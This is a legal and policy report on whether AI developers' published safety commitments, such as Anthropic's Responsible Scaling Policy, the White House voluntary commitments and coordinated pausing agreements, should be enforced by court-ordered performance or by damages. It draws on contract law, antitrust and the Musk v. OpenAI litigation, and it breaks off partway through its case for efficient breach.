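# Should AI developers' safety commitments be enforceable by compelled performance rather than damages?

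## AI developers' safety commitments and the legal remedies for a broken promise

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, publish promises about how they will keep those systems from causing serious harm. A safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to take or avoid some action to reduce the risks of its AI systems, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or withholding it until certain safeguards work. Most of these commitments are voluntary. The developer writes the text, decides what it means and can change it later, as some developers have done.

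Courts have long dealt with broken promises in ordinary contracts. A court can make the party that gave the promise (the promisor) pay money to the party that received it (the promisee). It can also make the promisor do what it promised, or stop doing what it promised not to do. In this report, "compelled performance" means remedies of this second kind.

Safety commitments don't fit this scheme well. Most of the people a dangerous AI system could harm never dealt with the developer and received no promise from it, and it is debatable whether a published safety policy binds the developer at all. The choice between damages and compelled performance arises either way, because a legislature or a large customer can make a promise binding and must then decide the remedy for a breach.

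### Four kinds of promise

AI developers make four kinds of safety commitments, and the kind largely determines how easily a court or regulator could tell whether a developer had kept a commitment.

A procedural commitment is a promise to take certain steps, such as running tests, publishing results or admitting reviewers. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In September 2026 it also gave outside evaluators permanent access, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026). A breach is easy to spot because outsiders can see whether a report was published within six months, though even a thin report would technically fulfill the promise.

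A prohibitory commitment is a promise not to do something. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* quotes a well-known example from earlier versions of that policy, in which Anthropic undertook "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a narrower, experimental commitment to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anyone with access to the company's records could check whether it had waited 14 days, while deciding whether a safeguard is good enough takes judgement.

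Resource commitments cover money, staff and computing power. In July 2023 OpenAI announced that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The magazine *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team in charge never received that share. An auditor could check the company's books to settle such a question, but unfortunately few commitments state an amount. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or investment for its published safety goals.

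An outcome commitment makes the developer responsible for a result. Before 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to bring its models' "absolute risk levels to acceptable levels", in its own later summary of the policy. Such risk cannot be observed directly. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the risk was low, or that it was high and the developer was lucky, so the developer's own estimate tends to become the main evidence of whether it has complied.

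Real commitments mix prohibitions with required outcomes. Anthropic's old commitment was worded as a prohibition, but it allowed the company to go ahead if the risk was acceptable, an outcome the company itself had to judge.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It was the first framework of its kind from any company, and Williams and Freund count eleven others that have adopted one since. The policy relied on if-then promises, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it replaced them. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as knowing enough biology to help someone make a weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic sorted the safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels, defining the second and third in detail and leaving the fourth and beyond largely undefined.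 If a model was about to reach the next level of capability and the matching safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development and deployment.

The commitment to pause always had an exception. In the 2023 text, it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor heading toward a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic widened the exception in the second version, of October 2024, which said the company might relax its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception appeared in a footnote. Many readers took the commitment as binding, and Williams and Freund write that Anthropic failed to correct them.

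Anthropic also changed smaller promises. In October 2024, it admitted in its revision log that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline (Anthropic, 2026). The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it first activated its level-three safeguards, the company amended a footnote so that the level-three security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasonably explained that it lengthened the testing interval because rushing makes tests worse, and it judged the risk from its lapses minimal. Under a contract, however, a party that misses a deadline usually cannot cure the breach by extending the deadline on its own.

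Version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, went much further. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause and introduced regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company calls "not hard commitments". The company argued that if one developer stopped while others pressed on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The most demanding safeguards became industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic commits to follow only under conditions that depend on its competitors. Anthropic did not lower any existing protection, and it still promises to maintain its level-three safeguards against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

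A goal without legal force can still get results. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding "jailbreaks", tricks that get a model past its safeguards. The method was meant to be at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic reported in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had finished on 6 October, though it judged its own success.

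Anthropic amended version 3.0 three times within about three months, and it lists what each amendment changed. Version 3.1, of 2 April, clarified the threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. The threshold is met if AI doubles the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, but not if it only doubles researchers' productivity. The amendment also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body meant to hold the company to its public mission. The Trust can now request outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and the rules for interim updates on single models. None of these amendments restored the earlier duty to pause, so pausing remains at the company's discretion.

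The difference soon mattered in practice. On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the AI-research threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, as Zinner reported in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). This threshold closely resembles the upper AI-research level in the old policy. Three weeks later Amodei revealed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to Lotz, it wanted time to secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run) and to improve its alignment (how reliably it pursues the aims its developers intend). Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

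Anthropic slowed down nine months after dropping its promise to do so. This is some evidence that the company was sincere, and it weakens any claim that developers act carefully only under a binding rule. But others can't rely on the pause much, because Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes such measures as voluntary first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time".

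### Promises to the White House

Developers have also made promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* include promises to "red-team" their models (attack them on purpose to find weaknesses), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights and publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same ground. Nobody set up a mechanism to check whether they complied.

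Two years later, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked compliance themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each based on a verbatim excerpt from the text, and applied them to each of the 16 companies. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what the excerpt described.

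The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and eleven scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 23%. The difference corresponds to one company, Palantir, which the paper gives zero in one place and full marks in another. Companies did best, at 92%, on marking AI-generated sound and images, but several passed only because they made no models that generate them.

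These figures measure disclosure, so a low score does not prove a breach. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything, and a firm may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. For the question of remedies, the scoring process matters at least as much as the scores. The two readers used the same documents but initially disagreed on about a quarter of the combinations, and Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording. It is unclear, for instance, what a company would have to do to satisfy a promise of "protecting children". A judge would face the same difficulty with less time and probably less expertise.

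Governments still use voluntary commitments. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord created no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026).

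### What a court can order

An everyday contract can illustrate the main legal remedies. Suppose Ana agrees to sell Ben her piano for $10,000 and hand it over on Friday. On Wednesday, a stranger offers her $13,000. If Ben doesn't get Ana's piano, a comparable one will cost him $11,500.

Damages are money paid to compensate for a loss. In contract cases the usual measure is expectation damages, the sum that leaves the promisee as well off as if the promisor had kept the promise. If Ana agrees to sell Ben a piano for $10,000 but sells it to a stranger for $3,000 more, and Ben has to spend $11,500 on a similar one, she owes him $1,500. She keeps the other $1,500 she gained by selling to the stranger.

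Specific performance is a court order to carry out the contract. Under such an order, Ana must deliver the piano and Ben must pay the agreed price. An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge might forbid Ana to hand the piano to the stranger or, if she had promised not to rent it out before Friday, order her to keep that promise. Anyone who disobeys either order is in contempt of court and risks a fine or prison.

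Disgorgement takes away what the wrongdoer gained, regardless of what the victim lost. Ana would give up the whole $3,000, and Ben would end up $1,500 better off than if she had kept her promise. Courts seldom order this for breach of contract. In the best-known English case, *Attorney General v Blake* (2000), a former intelligence officer and Soviet spy had published his memoirs in breach of a promise of secrecy. The House of Lords held that the Crown could claim the royalties his publisher still owed him.

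Some safety commitments suit these remedies better than others. A judge could order a developer to publish an overdue report, or forbid it to release a model before a named test is complete. But if the judge ordered the developer to keep risk low, neither of them would know exactly what counted as compliance.

### Money first or performance first

Whether Ben gets money or the piano depends partly on where he sues. Courts in common law systems, which include England, the United States and most other countries that inherited English law, award damages by default. They order specific performance only where money would be an inadequate substitute, and even then they may refuse. If Ana's piano is a factory model that Ben could easily replace, he will get his $1,500. If it once belonged to a famous composer, he has a good chance of getting the piano itself, because the Uniform Commercial Code,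 which governs sales of goods in nearly every American state, allows specific performance for "unique" goods. The rule dates from a time when English common law courts mainly awarded money. A claimant who wanted an order to perform had to go to the separate Court of Chancery, which granted one only if money was inadequate.

Civil law systems, which rest on comprehensive codes and prevail in continental Europe and Latin America, instead treat performance as the promisee's primary right and damages as a substitute. Ben would not have to show that the piano was special. Section 241 of the German Civil Code entitles a creditor to demand performance from the debtor. Article 1221 of the French Civil Code lets a creditor insist on performance unless it is impossible, or unless its cost to a debtor in good faith is manifestly disproportionate to the creditor's interest in it.

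The two traditions are closer in practice than this suggests. Common law courts routinely order the transfer of land, and many claimants in Germany or France prefer a quick payment to performance by a reluctant promisor. But a common law promisee who wants performance must explain why money is inadequate, whereas under civil law the promisor must explain why it should not have to perform. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so a private claimant who sued one of them there over a broken promise would normally start from the common law position.

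### Compensation and credibility

For Ben, $1,500 is a fair substitute for the bargain he lost. But a safety commitment also has a purpose that payment after the event does not serve. Legislators base their decisions about how urgently to regulate, and rival companies about how fast to move, partly on what a developer has promised. They have to decide before anyone knows whether harm will follow, so they need a credible commitment, which is a promise they can rely on because breaking it would leave the developer worse off than keeping it.

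Anthropic's own argument for version 3.0 depends on this point. The company gave up its unilateral pause because it could not count on other developers to hold back, and those developers have the same doubt about Anthropic. If each could be sure that the rest would stop, each would lose much less by stopping. Williams and Freund report that the revision led some people to lose trust in the company's commitments, though they had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause even under the old policy.

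The prospect of damages can make a promise credible if the sum is large enough and the developer expects to have to pay it. But Amodei, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), rejects the view that liability "is enough alone to ensure safety" and asks for regulation as well. A developer that expects to earn more from an early release than it would pay in damages has a financial incentive to release early, and rivals who make the same calculation will not wait for it.

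## Whether a published safety policy binds its author, and who could sue

A court can award damages or order performance only if the developer has a legal duty and the person suing has a right to enforce it. Under American contract law, a safety policy on a company's website probably creates neither. The standard guide to that law is the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, published in 1981 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. The *Restatement* is not itself law, but state courts, including California's, often follow it.

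### Offer, consideration and the right to amend

A contract begins with an offer. Under section 24 of the Restatement, a person makes an offer by showing willingness to enter a bargain in a way that justifies someone else in believing that agreeing will conclude it. A company can make an offer to the whole world. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), an English firm had advertised £100 for anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill met both conditions and won her £100. Unlike that advertisement, which set out how readers could earn the money, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes how the company intends to run itself. It contains no request to readers, so they have nothing to accept.

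Under section 71 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, consideration is something the promisor seeks in exchange for a promise and the promisee gives in exchange for it. A developer that publishes a safety policy may hope for goodwill, good recruits or lighter regulation, but there is no bargain unless somebody provides those things in return, and most readers of the policy have given the developer nothing.

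American courts have been sceptical of contract claims based on similar documents. After Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA, passengers sued it for breaking its online privacy policy. A federal court in Minnesota dismissed their contract claim in 2004, reasoning that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts and noting that the passengers did not claim to have read this one. Unlike those passengers, who had bought tickets, most people who might sue over a developer's safety policy would not be its customers.

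Section 33 also requires the terms to be certain enough for a court to tell whether the promisor has broken the contract and to choose a remedy. Amodei's 14-day wait between training a model and using it in research would probably meet that standard. A promise to keep risk "acceptable" would probably be too vague unless the text also named a test and someone to apply it.

Developers usually keep the right to change their policies, and lawyers call a promise illusory, and so not binding, if the promisor can drop it at will. But courts often enforce a promise when the power to change it has limits. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), a telephone company had told its managers that they would have job security unless its business changed materially. The California Supreme Court held that the company could end the policy after a reasonable time if it gave reasonable notice and did not interfere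 with vested benefits.

If a safety policy were a contract, the same reasoning would hold the developer to the current version until it gave proper notice of a new one. Anthropic's late round of tests in 2024 would have been a breach, but with enough notice the company could lawfully have dropped its commitment to pause. To make such a contract worth relying on, the parties would have to restrict amendments. For example, they could let the developer strengthen its safeguards unilaterally but require the promisee's consent to weaken them.

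### Reliance and third parties

Courts sometimes enforce a promise made without a bargain, under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Section 90 of the Restatement allows this if the promisor should reasonably have expected the promise to make someone act or hold back, the promise did so, and enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice.

An engineer who turned down a better-paid job because a developer had promised to pause dangerous work might have a claim of this kind. She would have to show that she knew of the promise, that she turned down the job because of it, and that relying on it was reasonable. Reasonableness would be hard to show if the policy included an exception or a right to amend. Anthropic's lawyers, for example, could answer a claim based on the company's old commitment to pause by pointing to the exception in the footnote.

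Even a successful claim might not lead to an order to pause. Section 90 lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires", and courts often award only what the promisee lost by relying on the promise. In *Kajima/Ray Wilson v. Los Angeles County Metropolitan Transportation Authority* (2000), the authority wrongly denied a construction contract to the lowest responsible bidder. The California Supreme Court let the bidder recover the cost of preparing its bid, but not its lost profit. The engineer might similarly recover her lost salary while the developer kept training its model.

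People harmed by a broken contract can sometimes sue on it even if they are not parties to it. Under section 302 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, they must be intended beneficiaries, meaning that the parties meant to benefit them and that giving them a right to performance would serve that intention. Incidental beneficiaries, who merely happen to gain from the contract, cannot sue. Under section 307, intended beneficiaries can seek specific performance where that remedy is otherwise appropriate.

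A contract made with a general wish to help the public rarely gives members of the public a right to sue. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), the US government had paid companies to train and hire disadvantaged residents of East Los Angeles. Residents sued, alleging that the companies had failed to do so. The California Supreme Court rejected their claim because the government had not meant to give them a right to sue, even though the contracts existed to create jobs for people like them. A safety contract would therefore need to name the people or organisations entitled to enforce it, but commercial contracts commonly include a clause denying rights to anyone except the parties.

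### Who might hold the promise

Under English law, a developer could make a promise that members of the public can enforce by signing a deed poll, a formal document that one party signs alone and that binds it to the people named, even if they gave nothing in return. California has abolished the special legal effect of sealed documents, so a developer there would more likely make a contract with a nonprofit and give it the right to sue. The public has a large interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but no individual has much reason to pay for a lawsuit over a small increase in risk. A well-funded nonprofit would solve that problem, provided it did not depend on the developer for its money.

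Customers pay for access, which readily supplies the consideration a contract needs. A bank buying access to a model could require the developer to guarantee that each new version passed named tests before release. The bank would have good reason to enforce this guarantee if a failure could harm its own business. It would have much less reason to sue over a biological weapon risk that fell mainly on outsiders, and it might prefer to get the new model sooner. An ordinary subscriber could hardly justify suing over a monthly fee, though consumer protection agencies can sometimes act when a company misleads its customers.

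An investor could make its money conditional on a safety covenant, such as a promise not to release a model without outside review. Some shareholders could also sue without a covenant. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's main business are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets shareholders with at least 2% of such a company sue to enforce that duty, with a lower threshold for some listed companies. But directors have wide discretion in striking the balance, and the law protects most informed, disinterested decisions. Investors also have a strong financial reason to favour early release, though a very cautious one could still insist on a covenant, particularly if it expected a disaster to destroy the company's value.

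Employees give their labour in return for what the company promises them, and under *Asmus* a workplace policy can form part of that exchange. A developer could write its safety policy into employment contracts, perhaps with a right to refuse work that breaks it. Employees are often the first to know of a breach. But many own shares in the company, and an employee who sued would risk her career over a loss she mostly shares with everyone else.

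Governments come closest to having the right incentive, since their citizens would suffer the harm. A government could make safeguards a condition of a purchase or a grant of land or computing power, which the White House did not do in 2023. To protect the public, the condition would have to cover all the developer's models, not just the ones the government uses. Enforcement would still depend on politics, because a later administration might waive the condition to get a better military system. After *Martinez*, the public could not count on being able to sue in the government's place.

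Rival developers have a commercial reason to enforce a promise to hold back, since those who keep it can lose a great deal if another developer breaks it. They also know the technology and can afford to sue.

### Contracts between developers

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) was an early proposal for such promises. According to Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), the scheme starts with tests of advanced models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and holds back related research. Once notified, the other developers pause their own similar work. Researchers then investigate the danger, and work resumes only when the models meet certain safety thresholds.

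Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the first, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they hire an outside tester and sign a contract with each other to pause when any party's model fails. The third replaces that contract with separate agreements between each developer and a shared auditor, who tells the other developers when one developer's model fails. In the fourth, the law requires them to pause.

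The contract between developers easily meets the basic requirements of contract law. Each promise to pause is consideration for the others, and a failed test is a much clearer trigger than an "unacceptable" risk. In the auditor version, the auditor is the obvious promisee but would lose little from a breach. Those agreements would work better if they named the other developers as intended beneficiaries, so that a company that had paused could sue one that had not.

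The main legal obstacle is section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn some kinds outright, including most agreements between competitors to restrict output. A contract to stop developing and supplying models looks very much like one of these. Felstead sees a considerable risk that a court would treat it that way, though the court might apply the rule of reason in an unfamiliar industry or where companies must cooperate for a product to exist.

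Felstead finds the auditor version somewhat easier to defend if the auditor is independent and the tests are objective, but one company's test result would still restrict another company's output. Voluntary pausing carries little antitrust risk because there is no agreement, but that also leaves a rival with nothing to enforce. A pause required by law is enforceable and avoids the antitrust risk.

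The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) shows how much the existence of an agreement matters. Musk's company xAI alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft told investors not to fund competitors. Its evidence was mainly newspaper articles, and the court found no direct evidence that competitors had agreed to boycott xAI. Someone challenging a pausing contract could prove an agreement much more easily, because the developers would have signed a written one.

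Antitrust law also affects the choice of remedy, because courts generally refuse to enforce illegal agreements. A developer could break its promise to pause and then argue that the promise was unlawful from the start. Private parties can bring antitrust suits too, so assurances from federal officials would not remove all the risk. Felstead proposes clearer official guidance and legislation to protect safety cooperation. As of December 2026, Congress had not passed an exemption for pausing agreements, and their legality remained uncertain.

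OpenAI has made a promise that could eventually lead to such an agreement. Its charter commits it to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that is close to building artificial general intelligence. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead points out that OpenAI has not defined which projects would qualify or who would judge how close they were. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would presumably need the rival's consent and might raise antitrust concerns. The charter leaves the details to later agreements, so a rival would struggle to enforce the promise as a contract today.

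Antitrust reform would also not stop developers from cancelling their contract, which parties can usually do by mutual consent. Two developers that had promised each other to pause could agree to resume, perhaps because a third was catching up. If the aim is to protect outsiders, someone other than the developers needs a right to object. Section 311 of the Restatement gives an intended beneficiary some protection against such changes, for example once she has reasonably relied on the promise, and the parties can agree to give her more.

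### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, a rival of OpenAI and a former donor, brought the main court test of an AI developer's founding promise. He founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and donated about $38 million. The court record in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* includes the founders' early agreement that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that a foundation would own the technology.

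In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In November Brockman wrote in his private notes that if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". Musk left the board in February 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on investors' returns and moved its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, and in January 2023 it agreed to invest another $10 billion.

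Musk sued in federal court in August 2024. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Gonzalez Rogers (2025) held that emails between the founders did not amount to an express contract, but she allowed a claim that their conduct had created an implied one. She dismissed a false advertising claim because Musk had not shown that he relied on OpenAI's public statements. By his own account, he had agreed to fund the venture in June 2015, six months before the founding announcement, which he had helped to write. Later in 2025, Musk had to choose between his theories. He dropped the implied contract claim in favour of unjust enrichment, a claim to recover a benefit that someone has unfairly kept, so no court decided whether the implied contract existed.

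#### The charitable trust

Musk's main remaining theory was breach of charitable trust. A donor creates such a trust by giving property with the intention that the recipient must use it for a charitable purpose. The recipient need not give anything in return, so the theory avoids the problem of consideration. But Musk still had to prove that he had attached specific terms to his gifts, and he had put very little in writing. Fortune (2025) reported that, at a hearing on his request to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, Gonzalez Rogers remarked that it was "a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake". She refused the request in March 2025, calling the existence of a trust a "toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that she also strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block the conversion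 if Musk proved there was a trust.

OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing (the right to bring the claim) and that there was no trust to enforce. State attorneys general usually enforce charitable trusts, but in January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled that California law also lets a donor sue, because the donor has a special interest in how the charity uses the gift. Musk said he had given on two conditions, that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and that it be open source, while OpenAI said he had made a general gift. The judge found enough evidence on both sides to send the question to trial (ruling on FindLaw). Neither condition concerned testing models or holding back releases.

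#### The remedies Musk wanted

In January 2026 Musk asked for the OpenAI nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion in disgorgement. He changed his request in April, three weeks before trial. According to OpenAI's brief opposing the new request (OpenAI, 2026), he now wanted the defendants, including Microsoft, to return their gains to the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, and unwind the restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025. The injunction he sought would hold OpenAI to its original charter commitments and put "any future product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction" under the court's continuing supervision, with contempt sanctions for disobedience.

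This would have been compelled performance on an unusually large scale. OpenAI objected that the judge would have to police its business decisions indefinitely, displacing the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had approved the restructuring after more than a year of review. It also argued that California law did not allow Musk to seek a director's removal, and that he could not recover money on the nonprofit's behalf. Gonzalez Rogers had already ruled in 2025 that Musk lacked standing to bring claims for the nonprofit. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making the request look impractical, but its objection to court supervision of every future product release is serious, because "original charter commitments" give a judge far less guidance than a promise to complete a named test.

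Musk dropped his fraud claims just before trial, leaving his charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims (Mekelburg and Burnson, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*, 2026). He still wanted structural changes and the removal of Altman and Brockman when the trial opened in late April (Axios, *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI*, 2026).

#### The verdict and the appeal

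On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The charitable trust claim had a three-year time limit. Musk argued that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment; OpenAI pointed to the for-profit subsidiary it had announced in 2019. The jury answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). When the verdict arrived, the judge was separately hearing evidence on remedies from Musk's damages expert, who had traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations.

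The jury was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal may be hard to win because the judge said substantial evidence supported the verdict, according to The Decoder (2026), and appeals courts are reluctant to disturb findings of fact.

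The case therefore left open whether Musk's donations created a trust, what its terms were and whether OpenAI broke them. It also left open whether a court would remove a developer's leaders, reverse its restructuring or supervise its future releases to enforce a founding promise. The ruling that a donor can sue may help others who give money to an AI nonprofit on clear written conditions, but it does not help people who have only read a safety policy. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling.

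The time limit could also cause trouble in other cases. OpenAI changed its structure in stages over several years, and developers often revise their safety policies the same way. A promisee who sues after the first small change may be unable to show much harm, but one who waits until the developer has abandoned the whole promise may be too late. A contract could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to report each change and stating when the time limit starts to run.

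## The case for letting a developer breach and pay

Suppose a developer breaks a safety commitment it made in a binding contract, with clear terms and a promisee who can sue. According to the best-known economic theory of contract remedies, a court should make the developer pay for the promisee's loss and otherwise leave it free to breach. The reasoning is that some promises turn out to cost more to keep than they are worth, and a promisor who has to pay for the loss will break only those.

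### From Holmes to efficient breach

Lawyers usually trace the theory to Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Massachusetts judge who later sat on the US Supreme Court. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Holmes described a contractual duty as merely "a prediction that you must pay damages" for breaking the contract. He was describing the law as it looks to a "bad man" who obeys only to avoid unpleasant consequences. Scholars disagree about whether Holmes shared that view. *The Efficient Performance Hypothesis* (Brooks 2006) points to an 1872 review in which Holmes denied that a legal duty exists where the law lets people buy their way out at a fixed price. But according to *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law*, Holmes was already arguing in 1872 that a contract creates only a duty to pay damages for nonperformance.

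In the 1970s, legal scholars turned this description into a recommendation. Robert Birmingham argued in 1970 that the law should encourage a promisor to break a contract if it could fully compensate the promisee and still profit. According to *Efficient Breach* (Klass, 2014), Richard Posner, later a federal judge, made the idea famous in his 1972 book *Economic Analysis of Law*. In a later essay, *Let Us Never Blame a Contract Breaker*, Posner treated a contract as an option to perform or pay, and so did not consider breach wrongful.

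A breach is efficient if the promisor's gain, G, exceeds the promisee's loss, L. Expectation damages make the promisor pay L, so it keeps G − L and will breach only if G exceeds L. The promisee receives L and is as well off as if the promisor had kept its word, so together the two are richer by G − L. When Ana sells her piano to the stranger, for example, she gains $3,000 and Ben loses $1,500, leaving the pair $1,500 better off.

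If damages were lower than L, promisors would sometimes break promises worth keeping, and if damages were much higher, they would sometimes keep promises that cost more than they were worth. On this simple account, only damages equal to L give the promisor the right incentive.

### A six-week delay

Suppose an AI developer signs a binding contract with a testing body, promising to delay the release of its next model for six weeks while the testing body evaluates it. Once the model is ready, the developer calculates that the delay would lose it $400 million in business. If it releases the model immediately, the testing body will lose $2 million in fees and wasted preparation.

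With expectation damages, the developer releases the model, pays $2 million and ends up $398 million better off than if it had waited. The testing body is no worse off, but nobody outside the company evaluates the model before the public gets it.

Damages of this size barely affect the developer's decision. If the cost of delay builds up evenly over the six weeks, it comes to about $9.5 million a day, so $2 million equals the cost of roughly five hours of delay. Even if the contract required a delay of only one day, the developer would do better to breach and pay.

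If the testing body's whole loss is $2 million, letting the developer breach and pay is the right result. Spending $400 million to produce something worth $2 million is wasteful, and requiring it would make developers reluctant to promise anything.

### Promises written in ignorance

The best argument for damages starts from how little a developer knows when it makes a promise. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, compares real contracts with a hypothetical complete contract, which would state what each party must do in every possible circumstance. Real contracts leave most circumstances out. Parties tend to omit a term when negotiating and writing it would cost more than the expected loss from the problem it covers, which is the problem's probability multiplied by the loss it would cause them. They also omit terms that depend on facts a court could not check, such as how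 hard someone tried.

Shavell's example is a custom desk that the buyer values at $1,000. Depending on what goes wrong, the desk could cost the seller as much as $5,000 to make. A complete contract would require the seller to make it only if the cost stayed below $1,000. Instead, the parties simply agree that the seller will make the desk, and the buyer pays in advance. If damages for breach are $1,000, the seller will make the desk when that costs less than $1,000 and pay damages when it costs more, so the desk gets made in the same cases as under the complete contract. If damages exceed $5,000, the seller will make the desk whatever it costs and charge a higher price at the outset to cover the risk. The buyer would prefer the lower price that comes with damages of $1,000.

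A contract that covered every contingency would excuse the seller whenever performance cost too much, so severe sanctions for breach would do no harm. The argument for moderate damages is therefore strongest for promises that leave many contingencies out, as safety commitments often do. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for instance, left its fourth and higher safety levels largely undefined.

A developer can't foresee how long a test will remain useful. Suppose the contract for the six-week evaluation specifies a set of biology questions. By the time the model is ready, the questions and their answers have appeared online and become part of its training data, so a high score no longer shows much about what it can do. If a court ordered the developer to carry out the contract as written, it would cost the developer $400 million, and the testing body would learn almost nothing. If the developer could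 instead pay $2 million in damages, it could spend some of the savings on a better test.

Researchers may also discover a safer measure after the parties sign. They might find that a limited release to a few hundred vetted users reveals more than six weeks of laboratory tests. Or the new model might resist misuse much better than the one it replaces, so every week of delay would leave the public with the more dangerous model. Anthropic's 2024 decision to test every six months instead of every three is a mild example, since the company argued that rushing made the tests worse. A developer bound by a court order would have to keep using the inferior measure until the promisee or the court agreed to a change.

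The cost of waiting is also hard to predict. A delay that seemed likely to cost $1 million when the parties signed could cost $400 million if a rival releases a better model in the meantime. Damages let the developer respond quickly, without first persuading a judge that circumstances have changed enough to excuse it from its commitment.

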